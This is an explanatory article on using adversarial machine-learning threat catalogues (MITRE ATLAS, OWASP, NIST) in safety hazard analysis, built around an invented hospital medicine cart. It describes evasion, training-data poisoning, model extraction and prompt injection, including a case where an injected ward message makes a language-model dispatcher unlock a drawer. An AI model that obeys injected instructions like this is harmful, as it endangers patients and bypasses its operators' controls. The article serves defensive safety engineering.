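# Using adversarial machine learning threat catalogues to identify hazards

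## What are hazards, threats and threat catalogues?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Researchers have described so many attacks that several organisations now keep public lists of them, called threat catalogues. Examples include MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP risk lists and the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute. Each entry describes one technique, risk or class of attack, and a security team can check which entries apply to its own system.

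*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces the safety methods behind hazard analysis to the 1940s and to military technology. Hazard analysis looks for ways a system could hurt someone, whether the cause is a worn part, a tired operator, a badly written requirement or an attacker. Threat catalogues use a different but overlapping vocabulary, which can cause confusion when they are used in hazard analysis.

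### Losses, hazards and causes

An invented example, a motorised cart that delivers medicines in a hospital, makes the vocabulary easier to remember. The cart has a camera model, a machine-learning model that detects people nearby from camera images. A drive controller brakes when the model detects someone in the way. A dispatcher built on a language model processes messages from the wards and can set the cart's routes, change its deliveries and unlock its drawers.

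A loss is a harm that an analysis aims to prevent. For the cart, the losses are injury to a person it hits, and harm to a patient who takes the wrong medicine or gets the right one too late. The people with a stake in the system choose which losses to consider. Examples in *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) include damage to vehicles, a failed mission and the leak of sensitive information. Losses can be deliberate or accidental, and slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, put both under the same definition.

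A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when conditions around the system are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest town is, and the plant's engineers control neither. They do control the release, so the release is the hazard. The cart has three:

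- **H1:** the cart moves too close to a person.
- **H2:** the wrong medicine, or the wrong person, is at an open drawer.
- **H3:** medicine arrives too late.

None of these necessarily leads to harm. Most people step aside when a cart comes too close, but H1 is a hazard because a patient on crutches may not be able to.

The words "whole system" matter when part of the system is a machine-learning model. A camera model that misses a person on a test bench hurts nobody, but the same error becomes dangerous once a controller acts on the model's output and drives a motor. Rismani and colleagues argue more generally that models in real products sit among other software, data sets, users and managers, and that an analyst who examines each piece alone overlooks the harm that arises from interactions between them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025)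 goes further and treats the model as an inherently unreliable module that engineers have to design the rest of the system around.

A causal factor is anything that can bring about a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts often mislabel causal factors as hazards, giving the examples "brake failure", "operator is distracted" and "hydraulic leak". To avoid this, they recommend checking that each hazard names the system and an unsafe condition, and that it mentions no individual component. They also advise keeping the list to around seven to ten hazards.

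The advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Hong and colleagues used a language model to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails, and they deliberately included harms well beyond injury. They identified 1,159 hazards and merged them into 50. One of the 50 is that the system has no central dashboard for monitoring its performance. This looks like a missing control rather than a hazard by Leveson and Thomas's test, because the lack of a dashboard harms nobody until something else has gone wrong.

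Part of the trouble is that the standards define hazards loosely. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61882, a widely applicable guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm" (IEC, 2016). A corroded pipe fits that definition, and arguably so does a hacker. An analyst could therefore copy an attack from a catalogue into a list of hazards, and the definition would allow it. The narrower definition is more useful when considering attacks, because it separates the dangerous state from the many things that might produce it.

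In security, a threat is a way an adversary could act against the system, and a vulnerability is a weakness the adversary can exploit. Adach's *A Hybrid Ontology for Identifying Safety Hazards and Security Threats* compares safety and security vocabularies concept by concept. It matches "vulnerability" in security to "initiator factor" in one safety vocabulary, and a security "incident" to an "initiating event". To join the vocabularies, Adach had to add "threat", "attack" and "attacker" from security.

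Her comparison puts vulnerabilities among the causes, which seems right. Suppose the camera model tends to miss people who wear a certain striped fabric. That tendency is a vulnerability. The threat is that somebody might wear the fabric on purpose, and the hazard, H1, is the cart driving too close to them. The same hazard can arise without an adversary if a nurse happens to wear a cardigan with those stripes.

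### Four kinds of attack

Most of the discussion of AI systems below involves only four kinds of attack. The first two come from an old distinction between attacks made while a model is in use and attacks made while it is learning, which *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits to Biggio and colleagues.

**Evasion** alters a model's input at run time so that its output is wrong. People often cannot perceive the alteration, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). In the hospital, a printed pattern pinned to somebody's coat might make the camera model report an empty corridor while the wearer is standing in it. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) rates evasion attacks as highly relevant to autonomous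 vehicles and less relevant to ordinary business analytics. The cart is comparable to the vehicles because it moves based on the model's output.

**Poisoning** corrupts the training data, or the model itself, before anyone uses the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) explains that the attacker may want to make the model perform worse in general or to plant a weakness for later. For example, someone could slip images into the cart's training set in which people in wheelchairs carry no "person" label, and the model would learn to ignore wheelchair users. The attacker could do this from far away from the hospital. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* also counts tainted open-source models and software libraries as poisoning, so the corruption can arrive in a component that the cart's manufacturer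 downloaded without knowing it was tainted.

**Model extraction** is the theft of a model through its answers. An attacker sends the camera model many images, records its output for each, and trains a copy on the results. The theft itself hurts nobody, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* describes the damage as a matter of privacy and intellectual property. It still matters to safety engineers because the attacker can practise evasion on the copy. The same survey notes that which evasion techniques an attacker can use depends on how much access they have to the model.

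**Prompt injection** places instructions in text that a language model reads. A visitor with access to a ward terminal might add a line to a message telling the dispatcher to open drawer three on arrival. NIST separates direct prompting from indirect prompt injection, and *SoK* (2026) summarises the difference as user queries versus manipulated resources. The visitor in this example is prompting the dispatcher directly. If the visitor instead hides the line in a document, and a nurse pastes the text into a ward message without noticing it, the injection is indirect. Checking who sent the message would not reveal the injection, because the sender is the nurse.

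### From attack to injury

An attack on a model reaches a person only through several steps. For two of the cart's hazards they look like this:

| Step | Evasion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Someone wears a printed pattern | Someone adds an instruction to a ward message |
| Wrong model output | The camera model reports an empty corridor | The dispatcher issues a command to unlock a drawer |
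| System behaviour | The cart drives on towards the wearer (H1) | The drawer opens beside a visitor (H2) |
| Loss | The wearer cannot step aside, and the cart hits them | The visitor takes someone else's medicine and falls ill |

A catalogue entry normally describes the first row and sometimes the second, but the hazard is in the third. Whether an attack leads to that hazard depends on details of the cart, such as how fast it drives, whether it has a bumper that cuts the motor, and whether a drawer needs a nurse's badge as well as a command. The same evasion technique, with the same success rate against the same camera model, might be deadly on a heavy cart in a crowded corridor and trivial on one that crawls along a service tunnel. No catalogue can determine this in advance. For example, NIST's taxonomy, as *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes it, sorts attacks by type of AI system and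 then by the attacker's objective, neither of which shows where people are in relation to the system.

The hazard can also arise without an attack. Glare, a dirty lens or a person lying on the floor could each lead the camera model to report an empty corridor, and the same events would follow. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a textbook case of such a chain without an adversary. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains that the landing legs vibrated as they deployed, which produced a false touchdown signal. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air, about 40 metres up according to Leveson and Thomas. A touchdown signal forged by an attacker would have led to the same shutdown. The sensors behaved as engineers would expect, and the software met its requirements, which did not account for the false signals.

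A threat catalogue entry is usually one of several possible causes of a hazard, and it can be a cause of more than one hazard. Prompt injection can cause the wrong drawer to open, but it can also send the cart to the wrong floor and make a delivery late. How close an entry is to a loss depends on which losses the stakeholders chose. If the manufacturer counts the theft of its camera model as a loss, model extraction is almost the loss itself rather than a remote contributor to one.

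### What a hazard log records

Engineers keep an up-to-date hazard log of a system's hazards and any action being taken to address them. Layouts differ between organisations, but a row for H1 might look like this.

| Field | Content for the cart |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H1: the cart moves too close to a person |
| Loss | Injury to a patient, visitor or member of staff |
| Causal factors | Dirty lens; glare; posture missing from the training images; evasion by a printed pattern; worn brakes |
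| Controls | Bumper switch that cuts the motor; low speed limit on wards |
| Owner | Lead engineer for the drive system |
| Status | Open until the bumper passes a test at full load |

Evasion appears in the third line, next to the dirty lens, where it belongs. An engineer can see at a glance that the bumper switch works against every causal factor in the row except perhaps the worn brakes. If evasion were in a separate row called "evasion attack", with its own owner and controls, it would be easy to miss that the bumper switch works against it too.

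### HAZOP and STPA

The rows have to come from somewhere, and two methods of finding them matter most for what follows.

Engineers first used HAZOP (hazard and operability study) in the process industries, where fluids flow through pipes, and have since extended it to software. IEC describes a procedure in which a team of specialists meets under a trained leader and works through a description of the design. The team divides the system into parts small enough that it can state what each is supposed to do, then applies a fixed set of guidewords to the properties of each part. The basic guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", with "early", "late", "before" and "after" for timing and sequence. Each pairing of a guideword with a property suggests a deviation from the design intent. The team skips pairings that make no sense. For the rest, it looks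 for causes and consequences, which a recorder notes along with any recommended action.

For example, a team can apply the guidewords to the flow of detections from the camera model to the drive controller. "No" gives the deviation "no detection although a person is present", with glare or evasion as causes and H1 as the consequence. "Late" gives a detection that arrives after the cart has passed its braking point. The guidewords prompt the team to look for deviations, but the members have to identify the causes from their own knowledge, and a team of mechanical engineers may never think of a printed pattern. IEC tells teams to consider foreseeable misuse and interventions by third parties, which can include attacks. The quality of the result also depends on the design description, which has to be accurate and complete before the team starts.

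In the version of STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) that Leveson and Thomas teach, analysts start instead by agreeing on the losses and hazards. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. In the cart's diagram, the dispatcher commands the drawers, and the drive controller commands the brakes and receives detections from the camera model. Third, the analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe because the controller withholds it, gives it at all, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, "The dispatcher unlocks a drawer while someone other than the intended recipient stands at it" leads to H2. Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller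 would act unsafely or why a correct command would not be carried out. Many involve an error in what Leveson and Thomas call the process model, the controller's picture of the world. The Mars lander's software had a wrong process model when it cut the engines.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causal scenarios that older methods, including HAZOP, found, and many more. This claim warrants some caution because they developed the method and their handbook mostly cites workshop presentations as evidence. Hong and colleagues, who favour STPA, concede that it takes a lot of labour and expertise.

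In the handbook, analysts use the same losses, diagram and list of unsafe control actions for security as for safety. Leveson and Thomas add a security question only when analysts write loss scenarios: could an adversary have introduced this flaw, or have injected, spoofed, tampered with, intercepted or learned of this command or piece of feedback? The question is general enough to cover a poisoned camera model or a forged ward message. To answer it, analysts have to know what adversaries can do to a machine-learning model. The handbook does not explain this, but a threat catalogue can.

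## What do the main catalogues contain?

Analysts who reach the security question in STPA can look for known attacks in four catalogues: MITRE ATLAS, two lists from OWASP, and the NIST taxonomy. ATLAS lists things an adversary does, OWASP lists broad classes of risk, and NIST lists classes of attack, grouped by what the attacker wants to damage. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts public sources on AI security into those about weaknesses, incidents and adversaries, and places ATLAS in the last group.

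### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, built ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) in the same format as ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* offers the whole catalogue as a single file with a version number. It contains five main kinds of record:

- **Tactic:** a goal that the adversary has at some stage of an attack, such as Initial Access (getting into the system) or Exfiltration (getting data out).
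- **Technique:** a way of reaching that goal, such as Poison Training Data.
- **Sub-technique:** a narrower version of a technique. AI Agent Context Poisoning, for example, has one sub-technique for an agent's memory and another for a single conversation thread.
- **Mitigation:** a defence against one or more techniques. Each has a category and a life-cycle stage, so Code Signing comes under "Technical - Cyber" and "Deployment".
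- **Case study:** an account of an attack, broken down into the techniques that the attacker used.

MITRE arranges the techniques in a matrix with a column for each tactic, and a technique can appear in several columns. The columns help an analyst see an attack as a sequence. Someone who wants to poison the hospital cart's camera model might find out which public images the manufacturer uses (Reconnaissance), prepare altered copies (Resource Development) and get them into the training set through a supplier (Initial Access). The manufacturer could stop the attack at any of these steps.

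Version 5.0.0 of MITRE ATLAS, from September 2025, contains 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The catalogue has grown since then. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases.

Summaries by other organisations disagree about the totals. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, from November 2025, and mentions further additions in version 5.4.0 three months later. An independent page titled *MITRE ATLAS* gives the same totals for version 5.4.0. One of them probably gives the wrong version for these figures. An analyst who needs a total can count the records in MITRE's data file and note the version.

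Version 5.0.0 also introduced maturity grades, which show how much evidence there is that a technique works:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked on a realistic system, either in a demonstration or in a red team exercise, where testers play the part of attackers.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used the technique in a real incident.

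Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users sort the matrix by grade, to help them prioritise. Safety analysts should use it carefully, because the grades do not measure how likely an attack is on a particular system. A single incident anywhere is enough for "realized", whether the target was a spam filter or a vehicle. Filtering out everything below "realized" would also remove attacks that work well on realistic systems but that nobody has yet caught a criminal using. The lack of a known criminal case is a weak reason to ignore an attack that could kill someone.

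Outsiders can submit techniques, mitigations and case studies for inclusion. Cunningham and Dotter give no criteria for accepting submissions, but the grades suggest that someone must first have made a technique work. Even "feasible" requires this, so a purely speculative attack fits no grade.

A catalogue's contributors may affect which attacks it includes. The sixteen organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank include five banks, several security companies and one hospital operator, but no car maker. Attacks that mainly concern vehicles or hospital robots might therefore take longer to be added, although Cunningham and Dotter offer no evidence either way.

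For a safety analyst, the most useful parts of an ATLAS entry are the description of what the attacker does, the maturity grade and the links to mitigations and case studies. The tactics are easier to misread. "Impact" refers to the adversary's goal of disrupting or damaging something, rather than to a loss, and the damage may be commercial. One technique under Impact, External Harms, covers harm outside the AI system, with sub-techniques for financial, reputational, societal and user harm. These categories are too general to show how badly a particular system could injure someone.

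### The two OWASP lists

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a non-profit organisation whose volunteers publish short lists of security risks. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10 covers models in general, including the cart's camera model. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs), such as the cart's dispatcher. The table shows the 2023 draft of the machine-learning list and the 2025 edition of the LLM list.

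| | Machine Learning Security Top 10 (2023) | Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input manipulation attack | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Data poisoning attack | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Model inversion attack | Supply chain |
| 4 | Membership inference attack | Data and model poisoning |
| 5 | Model theft | Improper output handling |
| 6 | AI supply chain attacks | Excessive agency |
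| 7 | Transfer learning attack | System prompt leakage |
| 8 | Model skewing | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 9 | Output integrity attack | Misinformation |
| 10 | Model poisoning | Unbounded consumption |

"Input manipulation" is another name for evasion, and "model theft" includes model extraction. The entries are much broader than ATLAS techniques. For example, the LLM list has one entry for prompt injection, which covers direct and indirect injection, whatever the attacker's purpose.

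Some entries on the LLM list do not require an attacker, which makes them unusually relevant to safety. Misinformation covers false output that people rely on. Excessive agency covers systems that give a language model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. The cart's dispatcher would have excessive agency if it could unlock every drawer when a delivery involves only one. The wrong drawer might open because of a malicious message, or because the model misinterpreted an ordinary one.

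Contributors to the LLM list propose risks, discuss them and vote until ten remain. Volunteers write and review the machine-learning list in public on GitHub. The limit of ten keeps the lists short enough to read in one sitting, but a real risk can be left out because ten others seemed more important. Some risks share an entry, as data poisoning and model poisoning do on the LLM list. An analyst therefore cannot conclude much when an attack is missing from a list.

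Each entry has a description, advice on prevention and example scenarios. The scenarios are often the best starting point for a safety team because they show how an attack unfolds in a particular application. The machine-learning list also scores each risk for exploitability, detectability and technical impact. OWASP cautions that these scores apply to the example scenario and that the real risk depends on the system, so they are unsuitable as severity ratings in a hazard log.

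*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises both ATLAS and the OWASP LLM list for limited attention to agents, harmful content and the life cycle of AI systems. Cisco was presenting its own framework, and the criticism about agents was already partly out of date for ATLAS, since MITRE had added a group of agent techniques three months earlier. The life-cycle criticism has more substance. ATLAS assigns life-cycle stages to mitigations, while the NIST taxonomy uses them to classify attacks.

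### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the current final edition of the NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025. They classify attacks in five ways. For the printed pattern that hides its wearer from the cart's camera model, the classification might look like this:

| Basis of classification | The printed pattern |
|---|---|
| Type of AI system | Predictive: the model classifies what it sees and does not generate text or images |
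| Life-cycle stage | Deployment, when the model is in use |
| Attacker's goal | To violate integrity, by making the output wrong |
| Attacker's capabilities and access | Can change what the camera sees, but cannot reach the training data |
| Attacker's knowledge | Anything from no knowledge of the model to a stolen copy of it |

These classifications help an analyst decide whether an attack is realistic. For example, a visitor in a hospital corridor can wear a pattern but cannot change the training labels, while an employee of the company that labels the images can do both. The life-cycle stage also helps the analyst identify who could prevent the attack, since the manufacturer controls training and the hospital controls much of what happens afterwards.

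An index at the front of the taxonomy groups attacks by the attacker's goal. It has headings for availability (whether the system works when someone needs it), integrity, privacy and misuse. Misuse means getting around the owner's restrictions, and the heading applies only to generative systems. The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, although a supply chain is a route for an attack, not a goal.

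The index has 36 lines but only 23 different identifiers, because some attacks serve several goals. Prompt injection, for example, appears under four headings with the same identifier. Model poisoning, however, has three identifiers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. In June 2025 NIST posted a notice that Vassilev and colleagues' report has an error on the page where the index begins, which matters to anyone copying identifiers into a hazard log.

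Vassilev and colleagues drew on published research, conversations with experts and their own work. NIST says the taxonomy covers the "most widely studied and effective attacks". It therefore has a solid basis in evidence, but researchers may study an attack because it is interesting or easy to reproduce, so their attention is a poor guide to what a cart manufacturer will face. Vassilev and colleagues also say that their terminology and definitions are a starting point and not exhaustive.

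Two of their exclusions matter particularly for safety. They leave out design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. They also do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. Their introduction mentions physical danger, including altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes, but harm to people is not one of the five criteria they use to classify attacks.

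NIST published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) still organises attacks by type of machine-learning method, by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The main change is a focus on agentic systems, in which a model chooses and carries out actions (NIST, 2026). According to NIST's announcement, the draft also has a new index for attacks on these systems, alongside the general one.

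The draft also uses "SI" where the 2025 edition uses "AI", so the same search phrase may not work in both. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence". The 2025 edition is safer to cite in a hazard log until NIST finishes the new one, because the draft could change after the comments.

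### Looking up data poisoning

Suppose that, in the earlier poisoning example, someone at an outside labelling company removed the "person" labels from wheelchair users in the cart's training images.

The obvious entry in ATLAS is Poison Training Data. MITRE reproduces ATLAS entries on D3FEND, its catalogue of defences, where *Poison Training Data* defines the technique as altering data or labels to plant a weakness that may be hard to detect. In this definition, a trigger in later data activates the weakness. This part does not fit the cart, because the model can miss a wheelchair user without a special trigger.

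MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* matches the effect better. It includes training a model on poisoned data, which may change the model's behaviour only for certain categories. The route is in a separate supply-chain sub-technique, MITRE D3FEND's *Data*, which covers attackers who change the labels that an outside labelling service produces. An analyst who stopped at the first match would have missed both entries.

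ATLAS has separate entries for poisoning with other aims or by other routes. MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers attackers who release poisoned data publicly, where a victim may pick it up. MITRE D3FEND's *Erode Dataset Integrity* covers attackers who want to make a dataset less useful and waste its owner's time. PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes ATLAS entries, lists *Erode Dataset Integrity* under Impact, which in this case means lost trust and extra work.

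The maturity grade also depends on which entry the analyst finds. The wheelchair attack fits both *Poison Training Data* and *Poison AI Model*, but PromptRiskDB grades the first "realized" and the second "demonstrated", which is lower. It also grades *Publish Poisoned Datasets* "demonstrated". The site's priority scores reverse the order, with 125 for *Poison AI Model* and 108 for *Poison Training Data*. MITRE does not give ATLAS techniques priority scores, so these are not part of the catalogue.

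OWASP's machine-learning list has one entry for data poisoning, with a spam filter and a network traffic classifier as examples. Its LLM list covers poisoning at several points, including initial training, fine-tuning and the data an application retrieves while it runs. The LLM entry would help with the cart's dispatcher but would be less useful for the camera model.

NIST divides poisoning into more types. Its index has separate entries for data poisoning, clean-label poisoning (the attacker does not alter the labels), backdoor poisoning (the attack relies on a trigger) and targeted poisoning (the attack causes errors on chosen inputs). The wheelchair attack is closest to targeted poisoning.

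| Catalogue | Main entry | What it provides | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | How attackers alter data or labels and get them into a system; a maturity grade; six mitigations | Accidental labelling errors; what a machine does after the model makes a mistake |
| OWASP machine-learning list | Data poisoning attack (ML02:2023) | Example scenarios; prevention advice; scores for exploitability, detectability and technical impact | A grade for real-world evidence; examples with moving machinery |
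| OWASP LLM list | Data and model poisoning (LLM04:2025) | Points at which poisoned data can enter an LLM application; example scenarios; prevention advice | A grade for real-world evidence; models that only classify camera images |
| NIST taxonomy | Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013) and related entries | The attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge; the life-cycle stage; mitigations and their limits | Flaws that arise without an adversary; how much risk is acceptable |

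The catalogues omit accidents, which is a serious gap in this example. A tired or badly instructed labeller could leave out the same labels by mistake, and the model would ignore wheelchair users just as it would after an attack. Checking the labels against a trusted sample might catch both the mistake and the attack, but an analyst working only from the catalogues would record just the attack.

### What the hazard log still needs

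Many hazard logs have the fields in the earlier example plus operating conditions (the circumstances in which the hazard can lead to harm) and severity (how bad that harm would be). The table shows how much of a row for H1 an analyst could fill in after looking up data poisoning.

| Field | From the catalogues | From the team's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Nothing | The cart moves too close to a person |
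| Loss | Broad categories, such as harm to users | Injury to a wheelchair user |
| Causal factors | Malicious labels, and ways for them to enter the training set | Labelling mistakes, glare, worn brakes |
| Operating conditions | Nothing | A narrow corridor where a wheelchair user cannot move aside |
| Severity | At most a general score for technical impact | The likely injury, given the cart's weight and speed |
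| Controls | Defences for the data and the model, such as records of where the data came from | Bumper switch, low speed limit on wards |
| Owner | Nothing | Lead engineer for the drive system |
| Status | Nothing | Open until the bumper passes its test |

The catalogues help most with the causal factors and somewhat with the controls. They cannot supply the hazard, the operating conditions, the owner or the status, because these all depend on a particular system and the organisation that runs it. Severity is less clear-cut, since a catalogue could at least describe typical consequences. HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, tries to do so in *compromised 3rd party training datasets*, an entry that reuses ATLAS's description of published poisoned data and adds a field for impact. There HITRUST lists biased outcomes and outages, but cautions that the impact depends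 heavily on the context of the whole system. For the cart, a "biased outcome" could be anything from an unnecessary stop to a broken leg.

Databases of past incidents can help more than attack catalogues with estimating severity. Krawczyk and colleagues describe the AI Incident Database, which held 1,366 separate incidents as of March 2026 and records who was harmed or nearly harmed in each. It includes accidents as well as attacks, among them an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian. Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors inconsistently fill in the optional fields for type of harm and sector, which makes it hard to search for comparable cases. The fatal crash shows that an autonomous vehicle can kill someone at road speed, but to estimate what the cart would do to a wheelchair user at walking pace, the manufacturer would need the cart's weight, its speed and collision test results.

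## How does an analyst get from a catalogue entry to a system hazard?

A catalogue entry describes something an attacker does to a model, while a hazard is a state of the whole cart. To connect the two, an analyst works out what the attack would change in one component, then follows that change through the rest of the system. This forward pass has six steps:

1. **Screen the entry.** Decide whether it applies to the system. If it doesn't, write down why.
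2. **Find the interface.** Work out what the attacker has to reach, such as the camera's view or a supplier's files.
3. **Restate the effect as a component failure.** The component's output is missing, wrong, late or unrequested.
4. **Trace the failure through the architecture.** Check what the other components do with the bad output.
5. **Link it to a hazard.** If nothing in the log fits, the log may lack a hazard.
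6. **Record the operating conditions** in which the attack could matter.

A reverse pass then starts from each hazard and looks for entries that could cause it.

### Screening entries and finding the interface

In version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), each technique has one or more platform tags: Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI or Enterprise. The tags are a reasonable guide to what to read first, but excluding entries by tag can remove relevant ones. The cart's camera model is predictive, and filtering for the Predictive AI tag would keep Evade AI Model but remove Physical Countermeasures, which has only the Enterprise tag. Physical Countermeasures covers adversarial patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts, and is the closest match in the catalogue to the printed pattern in the hospital corridor.

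A good reason for excluding a catalogue entry is a fact about the system that someone can check later. For example, an analyst might exclude deepfakes because "the cart does not recognise faces or voices". If the manufacturer later fits the drawers with face recognition, an engineer can search the log for exclusions that depended on its absence and reconsider them. If the analyst had written only "not relevant", the engineer would not know that this exclusion was affected.

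The interface is often easier to reach than the word "access" suggests. MITRE describes access to a model as anything from full knowledge of its internals to access to the physical place where the system collects its data, which for the cart is a public corridor. MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* covers attackers who reach a model by using a product that contains it. If the analyst decides that nobody can reach an interface, they should name in the log the control that keeps people out, because the exclusion depends on that control working.

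### Restating the attack as a failure

The third step restates an unfamiliar problem as a component that produces bad output, which safety engineers already know how to analyse. *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* (Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2021) does this for a home battery system. It adapts STPA's four types of unsafe control action to ask what happens if a signal is missing, wrong, badly timed, or stopped too soon or applied too long. For example, the battery's power controller keeps using its old configuration if it receives no new one, and it can put the inverter into the wrong mode if it receives a wrong one.

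Liew and colleagues also look for unneeded signals. The battery's monitoring unit had Bluetooth on by default, which gave attackers an extra way in, although no part of the system used it. On the cart, the most worrying signal of this kind is an unlock command that no nurse ordered.

It helps to consider wrong output and late output separately, because a control may work against only one of them. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) describes a test of each on a simulated humanoid robot. One test added random noise to the robot's perceived distances from obstacles, just before a safety filter used them to avoid collisions. The other supplied old distances, up to ten simulation steps out of date. A check for implausible distances might catch the noise but accept a distance that was correct a second ago.

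Liew and colleagues argue that it matters whether an attacker caused a component failure, because the cause affects which fix is worth paying for. If nobody could realistically inject messages into a particular cable, for example, a more reliable cable may be a better investment than modifying an old component to filter messages. They disagree with a method called SAFE, which ignores the cause because a corrupted message has the same effect on its receiver whether the cable broke or somebody tampered with it. Their argument is a good reason for the analyst to keep the catalogue identifier next to the failure.

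### Tracing the failure through the system

Tests on driving systems show that some perception errors disappear before they affect the vehicle. Others do "propagate and amplify throughout the system", as *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, warns of perception errors in general.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied printed patches that hide stop signs from object detectors. They filmed the altered signs on a real road, measured how often each detector missed them, and used those rates to simulate a car with tracking, planning and braking. The five combinations of attack and detector succeeded about 45% of the time on average, and the best succeeded 71.2% of the time. None made the simulated car run a stop sign in ten trials at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph). The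 car was always tracking the sign before reaching its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph that distance was about 15 metres, and one detector under attack still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

The attack can still be harmful. The same researchers then designed patches to account for the car's braking distance and the rest of its driving system, and report that the violation rate rose by around 70%. An analyst who had closed the entry after the first result would have been wrong, because that result covered only attackers who ignored the rest of the car.

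Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks of this type on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and vehicle, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But certain attacks made one vehicle function fail every time, so a low average success rate does not rule out a hazard in a particular vehicle.

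A likely reason for the low average is that the vehicles remember a sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, the attacker therefore has to fool the detector at every moment when it might register the sign, whereas making a false sign appear takes only one success. If the attack works independently with probability *p* at each of *n* such moments, hiding succeeds with probability *pⁿ* and a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 5, these are about 33% and 99.97%. Real video frames are not independent, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between them matters.

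The hospital cart can't fully copy this defence because people, unlike signs, move. But if its controller keeps detected people in memory even briefly, creating a false person may be easier than hiding a real one. A poster that looks like a person to the camera model could keep stopping the cart until its medicine is late, which is H3. An analyst might not expect that hazard from an evasion entry.

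*From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey of robot safety, recommends judging perception attacks by whether the errors lead to unsafe plans or physical actions, rather than by classification accuracy alone. A success rate from a catalogue's references therefore belongs in the log with the speed, distance and type of system used in the test. Without those details, a reader could easily mistake the rate for the chance of a collision.

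### Four entries on the cart

The table follows three entries through the forward pass. A fourth, model extraction, needs separate treatment.

| Step | Evade AI Model (ATLAS AML.T0015) | Prompt injection (OWASP LLM01:2025) | Denial of AI Service (ATLAS AML.T0029) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies because | The cart relies on a camera model to detect people | A language model reads ward messages | The dispatcher needs computing time for every message |
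| Interface | Anything in the camera's view | A ward terminal, or a document that a nurse pastes from | The ward message system |
| Component failure | Missing: no detection although a person is present | Unrequested: an unlock command that nobody ordered | Late: the dispatcher takes minutes to send a route |
| Effect on the system | The drive controller does not brake | The drawer opens | The cart waits at the pharmacy |
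| Hazard | H1: too close to a person | H2: wrong medicine or wrong person at an open drawer | H3: medicine arrives too late |
| Operating conditions | The pattern works within the cart's stopping distance, and the wearer cannot step aside | The drawer needs no badge, and someone other than the patient's nurse is beside it | The medicine is urgent, and nobody is free to carry it by hand |

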